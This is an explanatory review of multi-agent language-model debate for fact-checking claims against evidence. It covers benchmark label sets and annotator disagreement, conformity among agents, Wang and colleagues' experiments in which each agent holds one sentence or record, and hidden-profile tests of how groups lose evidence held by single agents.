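# Multi-agent debate for checking claims against evidence: accuracy, conformity and irrelevant persuasion

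## Checking a claim against labelled evidence, alone and in groups

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a body of evidence supports a statement, refutes it or leaves it open. Fact-checkers at newspapers and websites do this by hand. Researchers have also built software for it since the 2010s, and most recent systems rely on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in response to a prompt. An agent is a language model with a role and some material to work with. A single agent can read a claim with its evidence and choose one of the permitted labels as its verdict. In multi-agent debate, several agents each give a verdict, read the others' verdicts and reasons, and may revise their own before the group settles on a joint verdict.

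Debate is meant to let agents correct one another's mistakes. But agents can also abandon a correct verdict because most of their peers give a different one or because text irrelevant to the claim persuades them. Measuring how often this happens requires knowing what counts as a correct verdict, which depends on how people collected and labelled the evidence.

### The task and its evidence

*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as predicting a verdict y from a claim c and evidence E, written p(y | c, E). The verdict depends on which evidence is given. In the paper's example, evidence about the United Kingdom supports the claim "the legal drinking age is 18", while evidence about the United States refutes it. An agent that ignores the evidence and answers from its training has therefore not done the task, even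 if its answer matches the label.

Researchers may supply the evidence in advance, as a passage or a set of sentences, or the system may have to search a corpus, choose documents and extract the relevant sentences before judging the claim. Retrieval adds a large source of error. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built a simple system that searched Wikipedia and then labelled claims. It labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but 31.87% when a verdict of supported or refuted also required the correct sentences. More than a third of its correct labels therefore came without the correct evidence. That system is old and weak by present standards, but whether evidence is supplied or retrieved still affects how to interpret a debate experiment. If every agent receives its evidence in advance, a wrong verdict must come from the reading, the discussion or the label itself, not from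 a failed search.

### Three label sets

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote them from Wikipedia sentences, altering some, for example by negating a statement or swapping one entity for another. A separate group then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". They used the last label when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim.

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Its evidence consists of questions with sourced answers from the open web. It keeps the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", and adds "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but misleading. One example in its guidelines is "Alice has never lost an election", where Alice has only ever run unopposed. Because journalists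 tend to pick false claims to check, 62.0% of the test claims are refuted, and a system that always answered "refuted" would label that share correctly.

The AmbiFC dataset, which Thorne, Glockner and colleagues first described in 2021, uses the labels supported, refuted and neutral for both single sentences and sections of an article.

| Dataset | Source of the claims | Evidence | Labels | What the label applies to |
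|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Sentences from Wikipedia, often altered | Introductions of Wikipedia pages, which the system must find | Supported, refuted, not enough info | The claim |
| AVeriTeC | Articles by fact-checking organisations | Open web, which the system must search | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | The claim |
| AmbiFC | Yes/no questions typed into a search engine | A Wikipedia article chosen in advance | Supported, refuted, neutral | A section or a sentence |

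Labels with similar names can follow different rules. The claim "Shakira is Canadian" appears in the guidelines for both FEVER and AVeriTeC. For FEVER, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues told annotators to leave the claim undecided given evidence that Shakira is a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships and annotators should not rely on their own knowledge. For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow "refuted", because so much is public about Shakira that a link to Canada would have surfaced. Both rules are reasonable, but they differ over whether missing evidence can count against a claim. Two agents could read every sentence correctly and still disagree on this point.

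### Neutral sentences and open claims

The label "neutral" describes how one piece of text relates to the claim. A claim is open only if all the evidence together fails to settle it. If forty sentences are neutral and one clearly refutes the claim, the claim is refuted. An agent that sees just one neutral sentence can justifiably say only that this sentence doesn't settle the claim.

Checking a claim can also require combining evidence from several sentences. One FEVER claim states that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another identifies that county as the most populous. Both sentences are needed to support the claim. In FEVER, 16.82% of claims need evidence from more than one sentence. Adding up verdicts on individual sentences would get such claims wrong.

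Language models have trouble recognising when the evidence doesn't settle a claim. In *Co-FactChecker* (2026), a study of people and reasoning models checking claims together, two professional fact-checkers and three researchers worked through 14 real claims and found that the model often treated insufficient evidence as sufficient. One comment was that the model "does not realize that there is a world outside the retrieved evidence". The sample is small, but the error is serious for groups, because an agent that takes a neutral sentence as support or refutation brings a confident and baseless verdict into the discussion.

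### How annotators built AmbiFC

Glockner and colleagues published the AmbiFC dataset under that name in 2024, but the figures below describe the 2021 version. At least two studies of multi-agent systems use AmbiFC. In *Beyond Frameworks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give each agent a single AmbiFC sentence, and *Optimal-Agent-Selection* (2025) follows their protocol.

The claims began as questions in BoolQ, a collection of yes/no queries that people had entered into a search engine. Two crowd workers rewrote each question as a statement, keeping as many of its words as they could. "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." The rewriting was light because annotators who invent false claims tend to use recognizable wording, and a model can learn to guess the label from that wording without reading any evidence.

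Other workers then read the Wikipedia article that BoolQ listed for the question, split into sections of fewer than 20 sentences and shown in random order. They were told to use no outside knowledge. They highlighted every sentence that was enough to persuade them that the claim was true or false, and gave a verdict on each section as a whole. Two people annotated each section, and three more labelled it if the first two found supporting or refuting evidence. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues merged these judgements with MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, and discarded the least certain 5% of labels.

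AmbiFC contains 10,897 claims. (The abstract of the 2021 paper gives 10,987, but the training, development and test sets add up to the lower number.) The median claim comes with 48 sentences. Depending on the part of the dataset, between 86.6% and 88.2% of sentences are neutral, meaning they don't help decide the verdict. About 60% of whole sections are neutral. Useful sentences are also much harder to find in full articles than in FEVER's introductions. A model trained to extract evidence from FEVER had an F1 score of 75.4% on FEVER but only 19.8% on AmbiFC. F1 combines how much of the evidence a system finds with how much of what it returns is correct.

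### Disagreement among the annotators

Annotators often disagreed about AmbiFC sections. The usual measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance given how common each label is. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.361 for AmbiFC overall, but 0.522 on the introductions of articles and lower further down the page. It was 0.6841 for FEVER and 0.503 for AVeriTeC. The three datasets' values are only roughly comparable, because the annotators labelled different things and because kappa tends to fall when one label dominates. The AmbiFC value was also calculated from the raw judgements, before the merging and discarding, so the published labels should be somewhat cleaner.

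Most of the disagreement was about whether a section bore on the claim at all. Annotators split between supported and neutral in 20,366 cases, between refuted and neutral in 10,778, and between supported and refuted in 6,248. People thus found it hardest to tell weak evidence from no evidence. An agent must make the same distinction when it decides whether a peer's sentence is a reason to change its verdict.

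Some of the conflict comes from the evidence itself. In 15% of cases, a claim has both supporting and refuting sections, usually because the answer depends on a place or date that the claim does not mention, as with the drinking age. Within single sections, 23.1% of refuting ones and 11.3% of supporting ones contain both sentences that support the claim and sentences that refute it. If an experimenter gives such sentences to different agents, two agents can reach opposite verdicts that are each correct for the evidence they read.

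The labels are therefore better treated as a summary of human judgement than as the truth, and studies of other benchmarks give some idea of how common faulty labels are. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, not including AmbiFC, and found that 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The true numbers may be higher, because people inspected only the 344 examples that language models had flagged. After the corrections, MiniCheck, a small specialised verifier, fell from second place to fifth, behind larger models it had seemed to beat. *DeepFact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a stronger system. Its verifier disagreed with the labels of one benchmark, Factcheck-Bench, in 36 of 200 cases. Members of the team that built the verifier inspected these cases by hand and attributed 32 to likely faults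 in the labels or the claims, so the result should be treated with some caution.

A difference of two or three percentage points in accuracy between a group and a single agent is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless someone has checked the disputed items. Testing both on the same claims helps but does not solve the problem, because bad labels can hurt one method more than the other. Some apparent changes from a correct verdict to a wrong one will also be changes between two defensible readings.

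### The basic debate procedure

The form of debate that most later studies start from comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set the procedure out formally, including the closing vote:

1. Every agent receives the same question and answers it independently, with reasons.
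2. A program copies each agent's response into the prompts of all the other agents.
3. Each agent writes an updated response, with the question, its own previous response and those of its peers in view. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer after the last round becomes the answer of the group.

Suppose three agents must check the invented claim "Cyclists may ride across Tarn Bridge" against three sentences: the bridge opened in 1934, a cycle path runs along the north bank, and signs at both ends require cyclists to dismount. Agents A and C answer "supported" and cite the cycle path, while agent B answers "refuted" and cites the signs. A vote before discussion would give the wrong verdict by two to one. During discussion, A and C could notice the sentence about the signs, which they had overlooked, and switch, making the group unanimous for "refuted".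 But B could also see that it is outnumbered, decide that it has made too much of the signs, and switch to "supported". The group would then agree on the wrong verdict because of a cycle path that has no bearing on the claim.

Du and colleagues mainly used three copies of one model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and two rounds of debate. Their tasks were arithmetic, school mathematics, chess, short biographies and exam questions, none of which involves judging a claim against supplied evidence. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the agents will converge, but they nearly always did. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The researchers described the models as rather agreeable and suspected that this came from training on human feedback. They also saw agents settle on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it. Researchers still disagree about whether debate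 improves accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

The word "debate" has an older meaning in AI safety. In the 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, agents argue in front of a human judge, who gives the verdict without taking a side. Wynn and colleagues note that the procedure above, in which the agents revise and vote, is sometimes called deliberation.

### Majority vote, self-correction and Asch's experiments

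A group can reach a verdict by majority vote without discussion, and the votes can all come from a single model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 separate chains of reasoning from one model and kept the most frequent final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the method as standard and explains why it works. If each independent sample has a probability above one half of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right once there are enough samples. Even a probability of 0.3 can suffice if the wrong answers scatter over many values, but this is hard to achieve in claim verification because there are few labels. With three labels and a 0.3 chance of the right one,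 at least one wrong label has a chance of 0.35 or more, so adding votes makes a wrong verdict more likely.

In self-correction, a single agent reviews its own earlier answer and may revise it without seeing anyone else's. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied self-correction without outside feedback, which they call intrinsic self-correction. The models of that year struggled to fix their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after the review. Using a similar method, Du and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 67.0% to 72.1% in arithmetic but fall from 63.9% to 57.7% on exam questions, with margins of error of around five points on each figure. Self-correction is a useful control for debate, since an agent that changes its verdict after an exchange might have changed it on a second look anyway.

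The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic experiments on conformity in the 1950s. A participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The other members were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone almost never made a mistake. In the group, about a third of the answers on those trials followed the majority, though roughly a quarter of the participants never conformed. Conformity fell sharply when one other person gave the correct answer. In later interviews, some participants said they had come to doubt their eyesight, and others said they had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out. Asch's majority offered no arguments, so only its answers could have influenced participants. Agents in a debate usually give reasons with their verdicts, so a change of verdict may be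 conformity or a sensible response to a good argument.

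## When each agent holds one sentence of evidence

Most debate experiments give every agent the same material. *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang and colleagues, May 2025) instead gave each agent one sentence from AmbiFC and had the group settle on a verdict for the claim. Every agent ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Splitting the evidence makes it easier to judge whether an agent was right to change its verdict. An agent with a neutral sentence has good reason to adopt the verdict of a peer whose sentence refutes the claim, but the peer would be wrong to switch to neutral, since a neutral sentence is no reason to doubt a refuting one.

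### Ray Donovan and the failure of a plain vote

The worked example is the claim "Season 5 the last season was of ray donovan", about an American television series. (The word order presumably went wrong when someone turned a search query into a statement.) The correct verdict is "refuted". Each of the six agents has one sentence of evidence, and only one of those sentences is labelled "refuting".

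| Agent | Content of its sentence | Label in AmbiFC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The channel, Showtime, cancelled the series in February 2020, after seven seasons | Refuting |
| 2 | The first season began in June 2013 and had twelve episodes | Neutral |
| 3 | The pilot set a viewing record for a Showtime premiere | Neutral |
| 4 | The cancellation came without warning and shocked the fans and the showrunner | Neutral |
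| 5 | A week later the lead actor wrote that there would be more Ray Donovan | Neutral |
| 6 | The story takes place mainly in Los Angeles in seasons 1–5 and in New York in seasons 6–7 | Neutral |

If the agents follow these labels and use only their own sentences, agent 1 answers "refuted" and the other five answer "neutral". A plain majority vote then returns "neutral" by five to one. Each verdict is defensible for the agent's own sentence, but the vote counts it as a verdict on the claim. Adding agents wouldn't help, because most of the extra sentences would be neutral too. In the first version of AmbiFC, Thorne and colleagues counted about seven neutral sentences in every eight, so the share of useful sentences in this example, one in six, is slightly higher than in that dataset.

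The label on agent 6's sentence is doubtful. The sentence mentions a sixth and a seventh season, so the series did not end with its fifth, and this refutes the claim as firmly as agent 1's sentence does. An agent that noticed this would answer "refuted", but the vote would still be wrong, four to two.

Wang and colleagues list majority voting as not applicable to this task. (They call it "suitable" in the text, but their reason, that most agents hold inconsequential information, suggests they meant the opposite.) In the example, a vote would work if it treated "neutral" as an abstention. The result would be "refuted" by one vote to none, or by two to none if agent 6 reads carefully, with no discussion needed. This rule is fragile, because a single agent that mistakes a neutral sentence for support can produce a tie. It would still have been a useful baseline for measuring what the discussion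 adds, but the study doesn't include it.

### One agent with one sentence, or with all of them

Wang and colleagues first tested GPT-4o alone. It gave the correct verdict 90.5% of the time when it had all the evidence for a claim. When it had only one sentence of evidence, it scored 88.7% if the sentence's label matched the claim's and 19.2% if the labels differed.

The 19.2% score is well below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels, although the paper describes it as no better than a random guess. The score is this low because of how the experiment marks answers. Suppose an agent sees only that the first season began in June 2013. Its best answer is that the sentence leaves the claim open, but the experiment counts that answer as wrong because the claim is refuted. On supported and refuted claims, an agent that read every neutral sentence correctly and used no outside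 knowledge would score 0%, so agents can score low in this condition even when they read carefully.

The agent may have scored above zero partly by guessing, or by remembering from its training how many seasons a series had. It will also have met sentences like agent 6's, where a good reading gives the correct verdict despite the label. Wang and colleagues don't break down the other 80.8% of answers, so it is unclear how many were "neutral" and how many were the opposite of the correct verdict. The difference matters in a group because an agent that wrongly answers "supported" argues against a better-informed peer, while one that answers "neutral" does not.

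To keep the agents from relying on memory, Wang and colleagues restricted them to the text they had received. In their example, an unrestricted agent asked whether the Tower of London has a moat answers from its knowledge of history, while a restricted one replies that its excerpt doesn't settle the matter. The restriction is sensible in an experiment about sharing evidence, but it may have had a side effect. If an agent takes "the given text" to mean only its own sentence, it has a reason to stay at "neutral" even after a peer quotes a sentence that refutes the claim, and its obedience to the instructions would look like stubbornness.

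### Four choices in running the discussion

The groups differed in four respects, one of which was governance, or who runs the discussion. In a decentralised group, the agents stop when they detect that they agree, and take a majority vote if they reach a maximum number of rounds without agreement. In a centralised group, a coordinator (an "instructor" in the paper) chooses the speakers, decides when to stop and picks the final verdict.

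Participation determines whether every agent speaks in a round, only those that choose to, or only those that the coordinator selects.

The speaking order determines what agents can read before they write. When all agents speak at once, none can see what the others are writing in that round. When they take turns, in a fixed or random order, later speakers can respond to earlier ones in the same round. In one group, agents addressed only the peers they chose.

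Memory is the part of the earlier discussion that an agent can see. In some groups, agents saw only the full log of the last round. In others, each agent also saw its own running summary of the whole discussion. In the centralised groups, the coordinator wrote one summary for all the agents.

Wang and colleagues tested nine combinations. The token counts below are averages per claim, where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

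| Who runs it | Who speaks | Speaking order | Memory | Accuracy | Rounds | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | All | Simultaneous | Log of last round | 49.3% | 6.28 | 28,099 | 1,990 |
| Agents | All | Random turns | Log of last round | 68.8% | 3.99 | 15,368 | 1,284 |
| Agents | All | Fixed turns | Log of last round | 70.4% | 3.35 | 13,361 | 1,155 |
| Agents | All | Random turns | Log and own summary | 77.9% | 2.14 | 13,125 | 2,901 |
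| Agents | All | Simultaneous | Log and own summary | 81.4% | 3.46 | 20,074 | 6,780 |
| Agents | All | Fixed turns | Log and own summary | 84.4% | 2.00 | 14,600 | 3,073 |
| Coordinator | Coordinator's choice | Fixed turns | Coordinator's summary | 85.4% | 1.10 | 2,859 | 452 |
| Agents | Agents that choose to | To chosen peers | Log and own summary | 86.4% | 2.76 | 30,085 | 6,125 |
| Coordinator | Coordinator's choice | Simultaneous | Coordinator's summary | 86.9% | 1.16 | 2,111 | 490 |

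Every group did worse than the single agent with all the evidence, by between 3.6 and 41.2 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues do not state how many claims they tested, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller differences mean. The number may have been 199, because eight of the nine group results and the single agent's 90.5% match whole numbers of correct verdicts out of 199. (The 88.7% and 19.2% do not, perhaps because those tests counted sentences instead of claims.) With 199 claims, the single agent would have got 180 right and the best group 173, a gap that could easily be chance. If both judged the same claims, a standard sign test would find the gap significant at the 5% level only if the group was right and the single agent wrong on at most one claim. The top four groups would lie within five claims of one another, so their ranking means little. The worst group, with about 98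 correct verdicts, is too far behind for chance to explain the difference.

### Memory and speaking order

The clearest comparisons are between groups that differ only in memory. When the agents spoke simultaneously, adding their own summaries to the log raised accuracy from 49.3% to 81.4%. The gains were smaller with fixed turns (70.4% to 84.4%) and random turns (68.8% to 77.9%). This improvement is the best-supported result of the fact-checking experiment because it appears under all three speaking orders.

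A likely explanation is that groups with only the log forgot the important sentence. Suppose agent 1 quotes the cancellation notice in the first round. In the third round, the other agents can see the notice only if an agent repeated it in the second. A running summary can preserve it throughout the discussion. Forgetting would also explain why the least accurate group talked the longest, at 6.28 rounds on average.

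Other explanations are possible. Wang and colleagues write that agents speaking simultaneously can see the complete log of previous rounds. That seems inconsistent with a memory of one round, and it would mean the agents had nothing to forget. Writing a summary may help by itself, because it makes an agent go over the evidence again before it answers. With simultaneous speaking, agents that wrote summaries produced more than three times as much text as agents that didn't.

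Speaking order had a large effect only when memory was short. Moving from simultaneous speaking to fixed turns raised accuracy by 21.1 points with the log alone and by 3.0 points with summaries, but lowered it by 1.5 points with a coordinator. This makes sense if taking turns helps mainly by letting later speakers read the important sentence in the round in which it first appears. In Wang and colleagues' figures, mean accuracy was 72.5% for simultaneous speaking and 80.1% for fixed turns, and nearly all of that difference came from the groups with the short log. They nevertheless conclude that the speaking orders hardly differ in mean accuracy on this task.

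### What the coordinator contributed

The two coordinated groups scored 86.9% and 85.4%. A group without a coordinator, in which agents chose whom to address, scored 86.4%, so a coordinator wasn't necessary for high accuracy. But without one, the agents wrote 12.5 times as many tokens as the best coordinated group and read about 14 times as many.

In the fairest comparison, coordinated groups scored 5.5 points higher with simultaneous speaking and 1.0 higher with fixed turns than decentralised groups that had the same speaking order and wrote their own summaries. But the coordinator changed who spoke, who wrote the summary and who gave the verdict, so it is hard to know which of these mattered. Replacing the vote may have been enough to produce the gain. In a decentralised Ray Donovan group, several agents with neutral sentences must be persuaded before "refuted" can win, whereas in a coordinated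 group only the coordinator has to recognise that agent 1's sentence settles the claim. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that relevant evidence persuades the coordinator more readily.

The best group seems to have done very little debating. It averaged 1.16 rounds, and every discussion has at least one, so at most 16% of the claims can have needed a second. For the other claims, the agents wrote their messages without seeing one another's, so none could persuade another, and the coordinator then gave a verdict. This is much like giving one agent all the evidence, except that the evidence first passes through several reports. It is therefore not surprising that the group's accuracy is close to the single agent's.

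### Accuracy per token

Wang and colleagues introduce a measure that combines accuracy with cost, the token-accuracy ratio:

TAR = accuracy / (α × input tokens + β × output tokens)

They set α to 1 and β to 4 because an output token of GPT-4o cost four times as much as an input token. They publish the ratio only for the groups, rescaled so that the best group on each task scores 1. The unscaled values are easy to calculate, and the single agent's is far better than any group's.

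| Method | Accuracy | Weighted tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, all the evidence | 90.5 | 283 + 4 × 55 = 503 | 0.180 |
| Best group | 86.9 | 2,111 + 4 × 490 = 4,071 | 0.0213 |
| Worst group | 49.3 | 28,099 + 4 × 1,990 = 36,059 | 0.00137 |

The single agent's ratio is about 8 times that of the best group and about 130 times that of the worst. It was more accurate than either and cost far less. When one agent can read all the evidence, as it easily can with six sentences, these results give no reason to divide it among several. A group might still make sense if the evidence were too long for one prompt, or if different organisations held parts of it that they could not share.

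The ratio is also a poor guide to choosing between methods, because a method that uses very few tokens can score well despite low accuracy. The agent with one sentence whose label differed from the claim's was right 19.2% of the time and used 396 weighted tokens, so its ratio is 0.048, more than double that of the best group. It would be more useful to decide what accuracy a task requires and then compare how many tokens the methods that reach it use.

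The same care applies to the paper's statement that coordination cuts token use by up to 93.0%. That figure matches the difference in input tokens between the best coordinated group and the group that read the most, whose agents chose whom to address. A single agent with all the evidence reads 87% fewer tokens than the coordinated group.

### The hospital-discharge task

Wang and colleagues ran the same nine groups on a second task, using records from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised patient records, mostly from intensive care. The groups had to predict whether a hospital stay ended in death, discharge to extended care, discharge home with nursing or similar services, or discharge home without them. Five agents each held one part of the record: the account of the hospital stay, the major procedures, the test results, the discharge medications or the social history.

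On this task, two of the nine groups beat the single agent with all the information, scoring 59.8% and 58.8% against its 57.8%, and a third group tied with it. Nearly all the accuracies here also fit a sample of 199, in which case the leads are only four patients and two patients. An agent that saw only the account of the hospital stay scored 60.8%, more than any group or the agent that saw everything. The agents with the other parts scored between 33.7% and 41.2%, and a plain vote among all five agents scored 47.2%.

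Wang and colleagues designed the task so that agents would have to combine their information, whereas in the fact-checking task one agent may hold all the evidence that matters. Their example makes this contrast less clear. The correct answer is "extended care", and the account of the hospital stay ends with the patient going to rehab. The agent with that account needed little from the others to answer correctly. If many records contain such remarks, the main challenge in both tasks was to get the group to listen to the right agent.

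Here, though, speaking order had a large effect on accuracy, and summaries had little. The three groups that took fixed turns scored between 57.8% and 59.8%, while no other group scored above 50.8%. Random turns gave only 45.2% and 46.7%, although they also let later speakers read earlier ones. With simultaneous speaking, summaries lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 46.2%.

The particular order must therefore have helped. Wang and colleagues don't give the order, but they list the account of the hospital stay first in their tables. If the agent with that account also spoke first, the best-informed agent opened every discussion with fixed turns. The groups with fixed turns also finished quickly, in 1.03 to 1.56 rounds on average, and scored close to that agent's own 60.8%. We would expect both results if the other agents simply agreed with the first speaker.

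The fact-checking results may have the same problem, since the refuting sentence comes first in the Ray Donovan example. Fixed turns also did better than random turns in fact-checking, but only by 1.6 points with the log and 6.5 with summaries. In practice, finding the agent who holds the answer is part of the task, so the experimenter couldn't use that knowledge to choose the order.

### Did the neutral sentences cause the errors?

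Wang and colleagues expect the agents without useful evidence to mislead the others, and they treat 88.7%, the score with one matching sentence, as the theoretical upper bound for any group. But the single agent with all the evidence scored 90.5%. They attribute the difference to randomness from combining the inputs, which is possible since it is only 1.8 points. The other sentences may also have helped. For example, agent 1's sentence refers to "the series" without naming it, and agent 6's gives a second reason to reject the claim. In either case, 88.7% can't be a limit in principle. A group whose agents share everything has all the evidence the single agent had, so 90.5% is the fairer standard, but Wang and colleagues leave it out of their table of group results.

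These two scores also show that neutral text did no visible harm when one agent read all the evidence together, since adding mostly neutral text to the one matching sentence did not lower accuracy. In the groups, each neutral sentence came with an agent that could vote, write messages and start out at "neutral". Any of these might have lowered accuracy, and so might a failure to pass on the refuting sentence. The study has no condition that changes only the neutral sentences, for example by replacing them with blank text or varying their number, as researchers have done in controlled tests on other tasks.

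Final accuracy also doesn't show how a group reached a wrong verdict. In the Ray Donovan example, the group could settle on "neutral" because agent 1 abandoned "refuted" under pressure from its peers, because it kept "refuted" and was outvoted, or because it misread its sentence from the start. Only the first would be evidence of conformity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons behind the agents' interactions are hard to trace, and they do not report how often a correct agent changed its verdict.

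It is unclear whether the agents could see the labels on their sentences. Wang and colleagues call the evidence "pre-labeled" and contrast the task with the hospital one, where they say explicitly that no agent received a label. But an agent that could read "refuting" beside its sentence should have scored close to 100% in the matching condition, and the actual score was 88.7%, so the agents probably saw only the sentences. If they did see the labels, the worst group's 49.3% would be even more striking, because an agent would only have had to report its label and be believed by the others.

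The label for the claim is also uncertain. In *AMBIFC*, the published version of the dataset, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) deliberately keep the annotators' judgements as a distribution instead of choosing a single correct verdict. They attach those judgements to passages, not to whole claims. Wang and colleagues score against one label per claim but don't explain where it came from. The dataset's code repository, CambridgeNLIP's *AmbiFC*, describes a combined label for each passage in the data files, which Wang and colleagues may have used.

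The choice of passages also matters. Glockner and colleagues separate passages that at least one annotator marked as unclear from the rest. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to Fleiss' kappa), was 0.815 for the clear passages and 0.206 for the unclear ones that received at least five judgements. The sample was probably easy, since a single agent could hardly have reached 90.5% if most of the claims had come with unclear passages.

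All of this concerns one model, which is now old. A more recent paper, *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), tests newer models and records what happens during the discussion. Its 120 test cases are adapted from stories selected from an existing collection, Hi-ToM. In each case, an object moves several times, and each of five agents sees only some of the moves. The combined observations of three agents are enough to work out where the object ends up. The researchers ran groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, and asked every agent for a private verdict at five points.

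Before the agents shared anything, only about 7% of their votes were correct and more than three-quarters were "unknown", which is a reasonable answer for an agent with part of the evidence. After sharing what they had seen and discussing it for three rounds, groups of honest agents reached a majority for the correct location in 72.5% of 360 runs. Most of the failures ended without a majority for any location. Yan and colleagues ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and their task is harder than the AmbiFC one because no single observation is meant to settle the answer. Even so, the result shows that newer models can fail to find an answer when they have all the evidence for it between them.

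## How evidence held by a few agents gets lost in discussion

Groups of people also miss answers that their members could work out by pooling what they know. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this problem in 1985 with a design known as the hidden profile. Every member receives a shared set of facts that favours a wrong answer. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and the group can work out the right answer by combining them. Members don't know in advance which facts the others lack. In a 2012 meta-analysis of such experiments, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups talked far more about shared facts than about those only one member had, and that they reached the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

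### A hidden profile with four agents

In an invented example, four agents check the claim "The Corrin Museum was open to visitors on Sunday 9 June". All four know that the museum's website gives Sunday opening hours and that a guidebook recommends going on a Sunday. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| A | The museum's only public entrance is in the east wing |
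| B | The east wing closes to everyone during work on its roof |
| C | Work on the east wing's roof began on 3 June |
| D | The work on the roof took two weeks |

An agent with the shared facts and only one of these private facts would naturally judge the claim "supported", so a vote before discussion would be four to none for the wrong answer. All four private facts are needed to refute the claim. Without agent D's, for example, the work might have ended by 9 June. This is harder than the Ray Donovan example, where one sentence was enough to settle the claim and a vote that ignored neutral verdicts would have given the right answer. No voting rule can help here, because no agent starts with the right verdict.

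The group could lose agent C's date in three ways. Agent C might never state it, because a date for roof repairs seems unrelated to opening hours. Agent C might state it, but the others might keep citing the website. Or the others might take it into account at first, but the agents might later shorten it to "there was some building work", after which nobody can tell whether the work affected 9 June.

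*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned the design into a formal test for language models. Agent i starts with the facts Iᵢ = S ∪ Uᵢ, where S is the set of shared facts and Uᵢ is the agent's private set. The agent gives a first verdict f(Iᵢ), exchanges messages M over several rounds, and then gives a second verdict f′(Iᵢ, M). The task is a hidden profile if the right verdict follows from all the agents' facts combined but not from any single Iᵢ. (The paper's formula requires only that at least one agent starts out wrong, which is weaker than its description in words.) The test compares accuracy before discussion, after discussion, and when agents have every fact from the start and don't discuss.

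### HiddenBench

HiddenBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 65 tasks in which agents make a decision, such as where to evacuate a village, rather than judge a claim. The team wrote three tasks by hand, adapted five from experiments with people, and kept 57 of another 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when given every fact and at most 20% of the time when given only their own facts. This selection partly explains the low accuracy before discussion, but not the accuracy after it.

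They tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. For comparison, 96 people in groups of four worked on the three handwritten tasks, with 15 minutes to chat.

| Participants | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models | 65 | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
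| Gemini-2.5-Pro (best after discussion) | 65 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. People made better use of discussion, although GPT-4.1 did better on the tasks when it had every fact. Three tasks are too few to say much about people and models in general. The conditions also differed, because the agents' prompt limited each message to one or two sentences.

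Most of these models date from 2025, but the problem persists. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% on HiddenBench after agents spoke in turn, compared with 95.4% when it had every fact.

### Facts that agents never state, and facts that they ignore

Low accuracy after discussion could mean that agents kept facts to themselves or that they failed to use what they heard. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed the procedure in two ways on 18 of the tasks. In one, a program added all of an agent's facts to its first message. In the other, an extra agent summarised in each round what the others had disclosed so far.

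| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a summariser | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| With full disclosure at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

They conclude that agents can reason over the facts once they have them, but fail to share them with each other. The GPT-4.1 results fit this explanation well, but the Gemini-2.5-Flash results are less clear. Gemini's accuracy rose by 54 points even though the summariser could only repeat what agents had already said. Either the agents had already shared many of the facts without using them, or the summaries prompted them to share more.

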